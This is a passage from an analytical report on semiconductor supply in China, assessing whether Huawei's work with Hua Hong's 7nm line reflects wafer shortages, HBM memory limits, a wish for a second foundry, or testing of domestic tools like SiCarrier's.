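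In practice it would add a good deal less. The result is an upper bound for Huawei, because it gives Huawei every wafer, and other designers such as Biren will probably use the line too. The 950 is also made on N+3, so on an ordinary 7nm process the same design would need larger dies, which means fewer of them per wafer and a lower yield on each. Nor is there any reason to assume that a new line would begin at 40%, when SMIC took years to get there. (The formula does err slightly in the other direction, since real defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer dies.)

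### The objection that memory is the real limit

If 3,000 wafers per month would be enough for about a year's supply of Ascend 950s, SMIC should be able to make them with a fraction of its existing 7nm capacity. This counts against the view that SMIC cannot make enough chips for Huawei.

SemiAnalysis made this argument in September 2025. It calculated that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, and forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. (It also wrote that at most 20,000 wafers per month would produce millions of Ascend dies every month. This has to be a slip for every year, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies even if all of them work.)

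According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's production was limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package and feeds it data. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign stacks, mostly from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. About 7 million of those stacks arrived in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and the controls taking full effect. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. It expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough memory.

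SemiAnalysis also reported that Chinese trade negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. If so, officials who presumably knew the industry's needs did not consider processors the most urgent need. But SemiAnalysis was campaigning for tighter controls on memory at the time, and may have stressed the point for that reason.

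Epoch AI agrees that memory is the limit, but has a much higher estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. It arrives at 1.5 million Ascend chips by adding up the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining Samsung stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
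| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans, which is somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree that HBM is the bottleneck, but their findings are not fully independent because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis.

Prices give separate support. In September Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of its 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20% to 50% in two months, because of the cost of HBM (summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices at about the same time. Bloomberg put Huawei's increase at 60% and reported that the company had cited tight component supplies to its customers.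 A shortage of SMIC wafers would also push up prices across the industry, but neither report mentions one.

### Huawei's own memory and CXMT's progress

One reply is that Huawei has been working around the shortage. Huawei promised in its September 2025 chip roadmap that the 950PR would use Huawei-designed HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, roughly on schedule.

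Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM. In what seems to be a photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the processor dies for HBM, and its bandwidth is only half that of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT was already making in quantity. SemiAnalysis had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading AI models and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for the part of AI work that depends least on fast memory, and if Epoch AI is right, the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chip output.

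The 950DT does need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and there is less evidence of progress on that. Huawei designs this memory too, but it has given few details about who makes it, according to The Straits Times. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei's supplier had not been named. That makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic. Huawei is also due to present an HBM design at ISSCC, a major chip conference, in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A conference paper shows that Huawei can design HBM, but the difficulty has always been manufacturing it.

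CXMT's expansion should help, but with a delay. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 5,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip. Most of the capacity added late in 2026 will therefore not contribute to Huawei's products until the spring of 2027 or later, and other Chinese chip designers will want a share of it.

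### Memory now, possibly wafers later

At the end of 2026, the supply of HBM limits production of the 950DT more than the supply of processor dies does, so more dies from Hua Hong would not increase output of this chip, which DeepSeek wants and whose price has risen so much. The same applies to the 910C once the old stock of Samsung memory is gone.

The 950PR may be different, because it doesn't use scarce HBM. Whether wafers limit its output depends mostly on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. If defects are as dense as in Epoch AI's phone example and a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging, all the 950s expected for 2026 would take about 4,700 wafers per month. Every 10 million phone processors would take another 2,600, so if Huawei needed 30 million, its total would be about 12,500 wafers per month. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 is right, SMIC could supply that and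 still have most of its capacity left. If Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 is right, Huawei would be using well over half of the country's advanced output, and more than a dozen other designers would be competing for the rest. This calculation is rough, but it implies that the capacity explanation holds up against the objection about memory only if the lower estimate is closer to the truth.

The explanation is more convincing if Huawei is planning for 2027 and 2028. Huawei intends each generation of Ascend to double the computing power of the one before, but the 950 and 960 use the same N+3 process, and Epoch AI expects N+4 to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more of them. If the 960 contains about twice as much silicon as the 950, Huawei will need about twice as many wafers to ship the same number of chips.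 By then it will no longer have the TSMC dies, and CXMT should be making more HBM.

Huawei's other options for extra wafers also seem to be late. In 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reporting that factories it believed Huawei owned and ran might together produce more than SMIC by 2026. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that the Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China were still preparing to make advanced chips.

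Since a new process takes years to develop, Huawei would have had to start helping Hua Hong well before it ran short of wafers. Research at Fab 6 reportedly began in 2025, when Huawei still had TSMC dies to use and SemiAnalysis was forecasting that SMIC would soon have spare capacity. If Huawei was thinking about volume, it was probably planning for the chips it would launch in 2027 and after. That plan would still depend on China's memory makers, because Epoch AI expects HBM supply to keep limiting Huawei's output until about 2028.

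## The view that Huawei wants a second supplier as insurance

A company may want a second foundry even when the first has room for all its orders, in case the first stops delivering, raises its prices or prioritizes other customers. This motive would fit the timing better than a shortage would if Huawei, like SemiAnalysis, expected in 2025 that SMIC would soon have spare capacity.

No named analyst appears to have said that Huawei is working with Hua Hong to have a second supplier as insurance. SemiAnalysis comes closest, writing that Huawei wants to own the manufacturing of its processors and memory as well as the packaging, and that running its own factories would let it control and improve the process. But SemiAnalysis does not mention Hua Hong, and buying from a second state-owned foundry differs from owning one. The motive described below is therefore an inference from the facts.

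### What Huawei could gain

Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier within months in 2020 and now relies on SMIC for nearly all its advanced chips. Contamination or a power failure at SMIC could interrupt production of both Ascend chips and phone processors, even without new sanctions.

Hua Hong's line would be too small to replace SMIC. At 3,000 wafers per month, it could supply about a quarter of the roughly 12,500 that Huawei might need for its Ascend 950s and 30 million phone processors. That assumes Hua Hong gives Huawei every wafer and matches SMIC's process, neither of which is likely at first. Huawei could still use the line to keep its most important chip in production while SMIC recovered from a disruption.

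A second foundry might also help Huawei negotiate with SMIC, because a customer with no alternative has little leverage. SMIC raised its average prices in 2026. But Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers pursuing SMIC's 7nm capacity, so SMIC could probably resell whatever Huawei gave up. The benefit to Huawei should therefore be small during a shortage and grow as capacity becomes easier to find.

The third benefit is that orders at Hua Hong would give Huawei some production that didn't depend on which customers and chips SMIC chose to favour. However, if the authorities that reportedly help divide up SMIC's capacity also allocate Hua Hong's wafers, Huawei would still depend on the same officials.

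### What it takes to move a chip

Huawei can't simply send Hua Hong the files it sends SMIC. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the Shanghai exchange that a design fits only one generation of process. The same limit applies between two 7nm foundries, because each normally has its own process design kit.

The move would go roughly like this:

1. Hua Hong gives Huawei its kit. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit* traces these kits to the rise of foundries that only manufacture, which needed a new way to handle layout and verification with outside designers. A kit for a new process may keep changing while the foundry is still adjusting its production steps.
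2. Huawei redoes the physical layout, meaning the position and shape of the transistors and wires. It can keep the underlying architecture. It also needs versions of any ready-made blocks in the chip, such as memory interfaces, that work on Hua Hong's process.
3. A mask maker produces a new set of photomasks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer.
4. Hua Hong makes prototype wafers. Huawei packages and tests the chips, and corrects the design if they fail.
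5. Huawei and Hua Hong adjust the chip and process until yield and speed are acceptable. Huawei then has to requalify the chip, checking that it is reliable and works in its servers.

A chip's layout is probably harder to move between foundries at 7nm than in earlier generations. In Semiconductor Engineering's *10nm Versus 7nm*, David Abercrombie of the design-software company Mentor Graphics said that foundries had used very similar approaches to multiple patterning down to 16nm but diverged starting at 10nm. Designers have to assign neighbouring lines to different masks, and the rules for doing so now vary between foundries.

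### Cost and time

SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) puts the cost of a 7nm mask set at more than $10 million. It reports that several start-ups spent $50 million to $75 million on complete 7nm chips at TSMC, including software, design and tape-out. Gartner, a market research firm, had earlier estimated that a mid-range 7nm chip would take $271 million and about 500 engineer-years, according to Semiconductor Engineering. SemiAnalysis considers similarly high estimates from IDC and McKinsey far too high.

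All these totals are for new chips. Moving an existing chip to a second supplier should cost less, particularly because its software would need little change. International Business Strategies estimates that software accounts for about $314 million of the $725 million cost of designing a much newer 2nm chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. If software's share were the same at 7nm, removing it would reduce Gartner's figure to about $150 million.

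Huawei could afford this even at low volume. If it received only 1,000 wafers per month from Hua Hong, with a 20% yield on 910C dies and a quarter of the finished chips lost in packaging, it would get about 72,000 two-die chips a year. Spread over one year's output, a $75 million move would add roughly $1,000 to each chip, and Gartner's full $271 million would add about $3,800. Huawei was charging about $37,000 for a 950DT card in September 2026.

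A new line's lower yield could be a larger cost. If SMIC's yield were 40% and Hua Hong's 20%, Huawei would need twice as many wafers from Hua Hong as from SMIC to get the same number of working dies. It would pay for the extra wafers on every order for as long as Hua Hong's yield remained lower.

Time is a more serious obstacle than money. According to SemiAnalysis, every revision of a chip needs at least some new masks, another run through the factory and more packaging, which together take a few months. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions. Nvidia often gets from first power-on to launch in less than a year. These examples are new designs at established companies, but they suggest that a move to Hua Hong might take about a year if it went well and more than two if it didn't.

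For Hua Hong to serve as insurance, Huawei would have to prepare a chip design for Hua Hong's line before it needed the second supplier. If SMIC stopped production and no such design was ready, the new line could not help for many months. Huawei may already have followed Biren in using the line for tape-out without anyone reporting it. But if it started only at the end of 2026, it would probably have no finished chips from Hua Hong until late 2027 at the earliest.

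### Apple's A9, made by Samsung and TSMC

The best-documented example of a chip made by two foundries is the A9, the processor in Apple's iPhone 6s of 2015. Smith (2015), in *Apple’s A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC*, reported that the analysis firm Chipworks had opened up phones and found versions made by both Samsung and TSMC. AnandTech's *Dual Sourcing A9* estimates that using two foundries nearly doubled Apple's cost of taping out the chip and bringing it into production. Apple reused the processor architecture but had to create a separate physical design for each foundry.

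| | Samsung A9 | TSMC A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 14nm | 16nm |
| Die area | 96 mm² | 104.5 mm² |
| Whole dies on a 12-inch wafer (calculated) | About 670 | About 610 |
| Share of sampled phones | 63% | 37% |

The shares come from more than 250,000 phones whose owners chose to run an identification app, so they may not match Apple's actual orders. Samsung's die was smaller, so each wafer held about 9% more of them before accounting for defects, but Samsung's chips weren't necessarily cheaper, since yields and prices may also have differed.

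Some early tests suggested that phones with Samsung's version had much worse battery life. The technology site Ars Technica then compared two phones with their SIM cards removed and screens at the same brightness, as MacRumors' *Controlled Testing Supports Apple's Claim of Nearly Equal iPhone 6s Battery Life* (2015) describes. The TSMC phone lasted 2.2% longer in a Wi-Fi test and 4.3% longer in a graphics test, but 28% longer in Geekbench, which works the processor harder, according to Ubergizmo (2015).

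One pair of phones can't show how much of this was due to the foundries. Smith and Ho (2015), in *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs*, point out that chips from a single factory also vary, so either phone could have contained an unusually good or bad one. Apple, which had data from many more phones, said actual battery life varied by only 2% to 3%. Consumer Reports found "no appreciable difference" in two tests of its own, according to Ars Technica's *Consumer Reports* (2015).

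The A9 shows that a company can sell chips from two foundries as the same product, at least when it has Apple's resources. Apple could also spread the extra cost over tens of millions of phones, whereas Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. But each Ascend chip sells for far more than a phone processor, and Huawei could avoid mixing the two versions by putting them in separate servers.

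Apple never explained why it used both companies. AnandTech suggests that Apple may have wanted to avoid giving one foundry too much power, been worried about yields, or wanted to increase production quickly. Even in this well-studied case, outsiders could not tell whether Apple wanted insurance or needed more chips.

Huawei has used Ascend dies from both TSMC and SMIC. The research firm TechInsights identified TSMC dies in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei has therefore probably adapted an Ascend design to a second foundry before, although it did so after losing normal access to TSMC.

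### Whether Hua Hong could copy SMIC's process

Huawei could avoid much of the design work if Hua Hong's process were nearly identical to SMIC's. Samsung and GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry, openly agreed to use the same process in 2014. GlobalFoundries adopted Samsung's 14nm process in place of the one it had been developing and promised customers that both companies could manufacture from a single design file. Korczynski and Singer report that one process design kit would cover factories in Texas, New York state and South Korea.

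That agreement is also an example of customers wanting insurance. According to Electronics360, Qualcomm and a few other large customers were largely responsible for it, because they wanted an alternative to TSMC, which had gained a near monopoly on 28nm wafers in 2012.

A similar arrangement in China would save Huawei most of the new layout work, though Huawei would still need prototypes and requalification at Hua Hong, and probably another set of masks. Only designs for the process Hua Hong copied would benefit. If that were SMIC's older 7nm process, Huawei would still have to redesign the Ascend 950, which uses N+3.

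There is no direct evidence that Hua Hong has copied SMIC, only an unsourced guess by heise online. There is some circumstantial evidence. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei works with SMIC on process technology, as it reportedly does with Hua Hong, so Huawei's engineers could pass know-how between the two, with or without SMIC's approval.

Huali has also built on other organisations' processes before. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that Huali had licensed its original 65nm technology from IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and a memory process from the US company Cypress. It described such licensing as normal in the industry and a way to avoid repeating years of adjustment. These licences do not show where Huali's 7nm process came from.

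Equipment is one reason for doubt. A factory can reproduce another's process most easily with the same machines, and Hua Hong reportedly had help from Chinese toolmakers. If Hua Hong uses many tools that SMIC does not, it would have to redevelop at least some steps of the process.

### Risks the two foundries share

A second supplier is most valuable when its problems are unrelated to the first one's. Let c be the chance in a given year of an event that stops both foundries, and s the chance that a particular foundry stops for reasons of its own in a year without such an event. If the two foundries' own problems are independent, the chance of losing both is

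P = c + (1 − c)s²

Suppose each foundry has a 10% chance of stopping in a year. If the causes are entirely separate, c is zero, s is 10%, and the chance of losing both is 1%. If there is an 8% chance of an event that stops both, c is 8%, s is about 2.2%, and the chance of losing both is about 8%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the value of a second foundry as insurance depends on whether the same event could stop both.

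Imported lithography is one likely cause of disruption at both Hua Hong and SMIC. Hua Hong probably depends on ASML's immersion machines, as SMIC does, because China's own lithography systems are suitable only for processes down to 28nm, according to heise online. The Netherlands still allowed ASML's NXT:1980 machines into China in 2025, and SemiAnalysis considers them fully capable of 7nm. A ban on servicing ASML's machines or supplying parts for them could affect both foundries. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine in September 2025, but MERICS's *Semiconductors* notes that testing and volume production are often years apart.

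A second foundry might also help Huawei if Washington restricted SMIC but not Hua Hong, since US restrictions can target individual companies. But the Commerce Department's April 2026 letters targeted two Hua Hong factories before the 7nm line was known to be in volume production. A rule covering all advanced Chinese factories would leave Huawei with even less protection. A second foundry also wouldn't protect Huawei against a memory shortage.

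The remaining benefits mostly protect Huawei against problems at SMIC itself. Hua Hong could keep producing after an accident at an SMIC factory, and its yields might improve even if SMIC's did not. It could also supply Huawei with wafers when SMIC favoured another customer, unless the government decided which customers both companies favoured. Copying SMIC's process would be the cheapest way for Huawei to add a supplier, but it would weaken the second benefit because Hua Hong might inherit the same causes of low yield.

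Hua Hong may not be Huawei's only insurance. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025, with two more to follow in 2026. The factories' ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied having plans for its own. If these factories work, they would protect Huawei better than Hua Hong could against SMIC favoring other customers, because Hua Hong already has Biren to serve.

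## The view that the project is meant to prove Chinese chipmaking tools

Huawei reportedly backs makers of chipmaking tools as well as chipmakers, and new tools can be proven only in a working factory. Huawei and the Chinese state may therefore value Hua Hong's 7nm line more as a place to get domestic tools accepted than for its first chips. This explanation rests mainly on one sentence in Reuters' March report, in which a single source said that Chinese equipment makers, including SiCarrier, had supported the 7nm research at Fab 6. The source did not say that the aim was to prove their tools, so this is an inference.

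### How a factory accepts a new tool

Before a factory uses a new tool in production, it has to qualify it. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Engineers install the tool beside a proven one that does the same job, such as etching a particular layer.
2. Both machines run that step on test wafers. Every other step stays the same, so any difference in the results should come from the new tool.
3. The engineers compare the number of defects, how even the result is across each wafer, and how many hours each machine runs without stopping (its uptime).
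4. The toolmaker adjusts the machine, and the factory repeats the runs until the results are stable.
5. The tool starts to process a small share of the wafers meant for customers, and later a larger one.

Testing an etching tool or a deposition tool (which adds thin films) on the most advanced lines normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Some faults appear only after long use, as particles build up inside the machine or its results slowly drift. TrendForce relays a Financial Times report that new lithography machines of the type SMIC uses typically need at least a year of repeated adjustment.

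A toolmaker can etch a wafer in its own laboratory and measure the result, but it needs the rest of a factory to find out whether the etched layer ends up in a working chip. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback from factories as the critical barrier to using Chinese tools in advanced production.

Factories already in production have good reasons to refuse new tools. Suppose a new etching tool adds just 0.05 defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the yield on a die the size of the 910C's would drop from 40% to about 29%. A factory that ran 3,000 wafers a month through the tool would lose about 27,000 working dies a month, and it might not notice at first, since wafers take months to become finished chips. A trial of 100 wafers would lose about 900 working dies.

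Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, recommended batches of up to 100 wafers on Chinese state television in May 2026. Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, China's leading maker of etching tools, appeared with him and complained that Chinese customers still chose foreign machines out of habit. SMIC has little reason to offer its 7nm lines for testing tools, because more than a dozen chip designers want the capacity. Tom's Hardware also reports that problems with maintaining and validating equipment had already reduced SMIC's yield in 2025. The best argument for this explanation is that a new line at Hua Hong has few customers whose orders testing could disrupt.

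Chinese factories may be more cooperative than Yin suggested, though. In *China Semicap*, a report for the brokerage Bernstein, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) trace a change to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Until then, factories had treated domestic toolmakers as backups, because buying foreign machines was the quickest way to improve. Afterwards they risked having no tools for their next expansion, so leading factories let domestic companies test even early prototypes on production lines. If they are right, Hua Hong would be a useful test site but not the only one.

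### SiCarrier

SiCarrier kept a low profile until March 2025, when it showed about 30 machines at Semicon China, a trade fair in Shanghai. Accounts of its founding differ because there are two companies. Corporate records cited by zhangxinyue (2025) date the parent, SiCarrier Technology, to 2021 and SiCarrier Industrial to 2022. The same records show that Shenzhen's city government owns both through Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group.

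Huawei is not among the reported owners, and the evidence for its involvement concerns people and technology. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that SiCarrier began as part of a Huawei laboratory. A Nikkei report copied on the forum SemiWiki describes the two companies working together on the problems of putting a manufacturing process into practice in a factory. Huawei denies any link, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

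The US government did not accept that SiCarrier was independent. In December 2024 it put SiCarrier on the Entity List, along with Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that is developing a lithography machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cites a significant risk that the two companies would contribute to Huawei's part in China's effort to make advanced chips. By default, officials refuse applications for a licence to supply SiCarrier. The notice includes no evidence about SiCarrier's ownership or its work for Huawei.

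SiCarrier's range is unusually broad for such a young company. Most Chinese toolmakers specialise in one or two types of equipment, but Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full spectrum of chipmaking equipment* reports that SiCarrier's catalogue includes almost every type used to process wafers. Chen (2025) writes in *China’s new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions* that SiCarrier advertised the new products as "100 per cent domestically controllable".

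SiCarrier also drew attention in 2023 with a patent on making 5nm chips without EUV, using multiple patterning. The method relies heavily on deposition and etching, and SiCarrier wants to sell tools for both, so a 7nm line would be a good place to test them. But a patent does not show whether any factory uses the method or what yield it gets.

By 2025, SiCarrier had announced far more tools than it had sold. Verdict, summarising a 2025 Reuters report, cites two people who said most of the company's equipment was still in development and not ready for mass production. The main exception is equipment that measures wafers or checks them for defects. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) reports that leading Chinese factories had already bought some of these tools. They may be easier to introduce, since they don't alter the wafer.

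AMEC is much further along. By the end of June 2026, its machines had more than 8,800 processing chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The figures are the company's own and don't show how many of the lines make advanced chips.

| Equipment | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| SiCarrier's etching and deposition tools | Mostly in development in 2025 |
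| SiCarrier's measurement and inspection tools | Some sold to leading Chinese factories |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion lithography machine | On test at SMIC, which is thought to want it for 28nm production in 2027 |
| AMEC's etching and deposition tools | In production on many lines |

Reuters did not name the Shenzhen facility where SiCarrier tested its equipment in 2025, or report the results. If SiCarrier then installed tools at Fab 6 in the second half of that year, a normal qualification would end sometime in 2027, later than Hua Hong planned to have its first 7nm capacity. Either the first production will depend mostly on tools with a longer record, or Hua Hong is accepting new tools faster than factories normally do.

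SiCarrier also needs customers for commercial reasons. Li's *Huawei-tied SiCarrier guns for US$2.8 billion funding* reports that in 2025 the company was trying to raise $2.8 billion by selling about a quarter of a subsidiary that did not include its lithography business. Most of the money was meant for research and development. Acceptance by a 7nm factory would make it much easier for SiCarrier to attract investors and sell its products to other chipmakers.

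SiCarrier already had a connection to SMIC. TrendForce cites a Chinese newspaper report from March 2025 that SiCarrier's technology chief, Dai Jun, sat on SMIC's board and was a supervisor of the second phase of China's national chip fund. That fund also invested in Huali in April 2025. These roles do not show that Dai arranged anything at either foundry, but they weaken the argument that SiCarrier had to go to Hua Hong because it had no way into SMIC.

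### Other factories where Huawei could test tools

Huawei reportedly has ties to several other chip factories, and at least two of them already do this kind of work. Nikkei Asia's sources describe PengXinWei as an important research base for Huawei, with lines for test production. They say JHICC, a former memory maker, has become a key place for Chinese companies to try out new equipment and materials.

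| Factory | Products | Evidence of a link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own plant, Shenzhen | 7nm phone and Ascend chips | The Financial Times reports that Huawei runs it; Huawei has denied planning its own factories |
| PengXinWei, Shenzhen | 28nm at first, with 14nm and 7nm planned | Bloomberg reports that a former Huawei executive runs it; Nikkei's sources describe its research for Huawei |
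| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Memory | The Financial Times reports that it supplies Huawei; Huawei denies a link |
| JHICC, Fujian | Formerly memory | Bloomberg reports that Huawei acquired its factory |
| Si'En, Qingdao | Power chips | Bloomberg reports that Huawei acquired its factory |
| Dongguan Guangmao | Chips finer than 10nm planned | Nikkei's sources say that Huawei and the city government support it |

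The Bloomberg claims come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, and those about PengXinWei come from Clarke's *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry*. PengXinWei also shares a state investor with SiCarrier, according to ARPU's *China's SiCarrier Aims to Challenge ASML's Dominance in Chip Equipment*. Some counts are higher, such as the claim relayed by DIGITIMES Asia that Huawei controls seven companies with 11 factories, but this comes from unnamed industry sources in the South Korean press.

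Huawei has many sites where it could test tools, so it would need a particular reason to use Hua Hong. One possible reason is that Fab 6 was already in production, so engineers could compare new tools with machines known to work. Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested domestic equipment in its own plant, and when many tools are new, engineers have trouble telling which one spoiled a wafer. Fab 6 also has a running cleanroom and staff with experience in logic chips, whereas JHICC's background is in memory.

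Access to imported tools may have mattered too. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists PengXinWei, SwaySure and JHICC among the companies under the strictest type of Entity List restriction, which also covers some equipment made outside the United States. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered a halt to certain shipments to Fab 6, which suggests that American toolmakers were still supplying it until then.

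But trained staff, a working cleanroom and imported machines would attract Huawei just as much if it only wanted chips. They explain why it might choose Fab 6 over a newer factory, but they are little evidence of its purpose.

### What counts against this explanation

The main equipment suppliers are unknown, so SiCarrier could have supplied machines for most of the manufacturing steps or only a few measuring tools. If most of the equipment is foreign, proving Chinese tools may be a useful side effect of the project but is unlikely to be its main purpose.

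The planned size of the line also suggests that it is meant to supply chips for use, not just to test tools. At 3,000 wafers per month, the factory could run thirty of Chang's 100-wafer trials every month, and Hua Hong reportedly intends to expand it. A toolmaker does need long production runs in the last stages of qualification, but hardly on that scale. *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* reports that Huawei plans to move some Ascend production there, which supports the same conclusion.

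Even a line full of Chinese tools would not show that the project is meant to prove them, because Hua Hong may have to buy them anyway. Beijing reportedly approves new capacity only if the chipmaker gets at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). If officials applied that rule to the 7nm line, Hua Hong would have to use domestic tools to build it, whatever Huawei wanted.

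### How much domestic equipment Chinese factories buy

Estimates of the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025 fall into two groups. A second *China Semicap* report from Bernstein, by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), puts it at 21%, up from 16% in 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) gives 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) reports a figure of 35% from both the China Semiconductor Industry Association and the accounting firm Deloitte China. The two groups of estimates probably measure different things. Bernstein's is based largely on the revenue of publicly traded companies, so it may miss some of SiCarrier's sales.

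Differences between tool types are larger. The Tom's Hardware figures below, some of which come from the Chinese industry site Ijiwei, mostly reflect older processes.

| Type of tool | What it does | Bernstein, 2025 | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist stripping | Removes the light-sensitive coating | Not given | Over 80% |
| Dry etching | Cuts patterns with charged gas | 31% | 50% to 60% |
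| Deposition | Adds thin films | 27% | 20% to 30% |
| Doping | Adds atoms that change how silicon conducts | 13% | Not given |
| Process control | Measures wafers and finds defects | 10% | Not given |
| Track | Applies and develops the light-sensitive coating | Low single digits | Not given |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Low single digits | Below 5% |

None of these figures is specific to 7nm, but Lin and colleagues say that before 2025, makers of advanced logic chips and flash memory drove most of the increase because their need was most urgent. That suggests advanced production lines were already using some domestic etching and deposition tools before Hua Hong began its research. By Bernstein's count, AMEC and its rival Naura make 95% of domestic etching tools, so Hua Hong could choose suppliers more established than SiCarrier.

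A test line would be more useful for the types of equipment where China is weak. Process control is one of these, and SiCarrier has had some success there. Lithography is the weakest, but SMIC is already testing Yuliangsheng's machine. That machine resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008, and Tom's Hardware considers it unlikely that China will make chips below 10nm with only domestic equipment before 2030. Chinese industry leaders seem to have a similar date in mind. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (March 2026) listed a domestic 7nm line among the industry's goals for 2030. If a domestic line was still a goal then, Hua Hong's first 7nm line probably depends on imported lithography.

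### Whether the initiative came from Huawei or the state

The direct evidence suggests that the state, more than Huawei, is driving the project. Nikkei's three sources linked Hua Hong's move into advanced chips to government demands, and only one mentioned Huawei's help. State-backed shareholders also provided nearly all of Huali's new capital in 2025, which is consistent with this.

National policy also gives Beijing a reason to want domestic tools in particular. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that an official of China's main planning agency promised in August 2026 to seek decisive breakthroughs across the chip supply chain. TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026) reports that senior figures from SMIC, Naura and other companies called in March for a nationwide effort to create a Chinese equivalent of ASML. Neither statement mentions Hua Hong.

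SiCarrier's presence is the best sign of a larger role for Huawei. SiCarrier belongs to Shenzhen, while Fab 6 belongs to Shanghai, which has its own toolmakers to promote. In February 2026, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) published a list of test-production sites the city intended to develop. The first was ACM Research's site for advanced chipmaking equipment. ACM makes cleaning tools in Shanghai. If the city had started the 7nm project to help its own toolmakers, a Shenzhen company would be an odd choice of partner. However, Reuters' source said there were other domestic suppliers, and Reuters may have named SiCarrier only because of its connection to Huawei.

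However, Biren, a rival chip designer from Shanghai, reportedly uses the line too, which makes more sense if officials wanted a factory for the whole industry. If Huawei's chips later got priority, that would not prove that Huawei had started the project, because Nikkei's sources say the authorities already give Huawei the most support in allocating production capacity.

The terms of the tool trials would be more informative. If Huawei pays for the wafers that SiCarrier's machines spoil, and SiCarrier gets test results that its rivals don't, the project probably serves Huawei's own plans. If Hua Hong or a state fund bears the cost, and AMEC, Naura and others can test on the same terms, the project looks more like industrial policy. It would also help to know the order of events, particularly whether Huali's shareholders approved spending on 7nm before Huawei's engineers became involved.

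## Whether Hua Hong can make 7nm chips in volume

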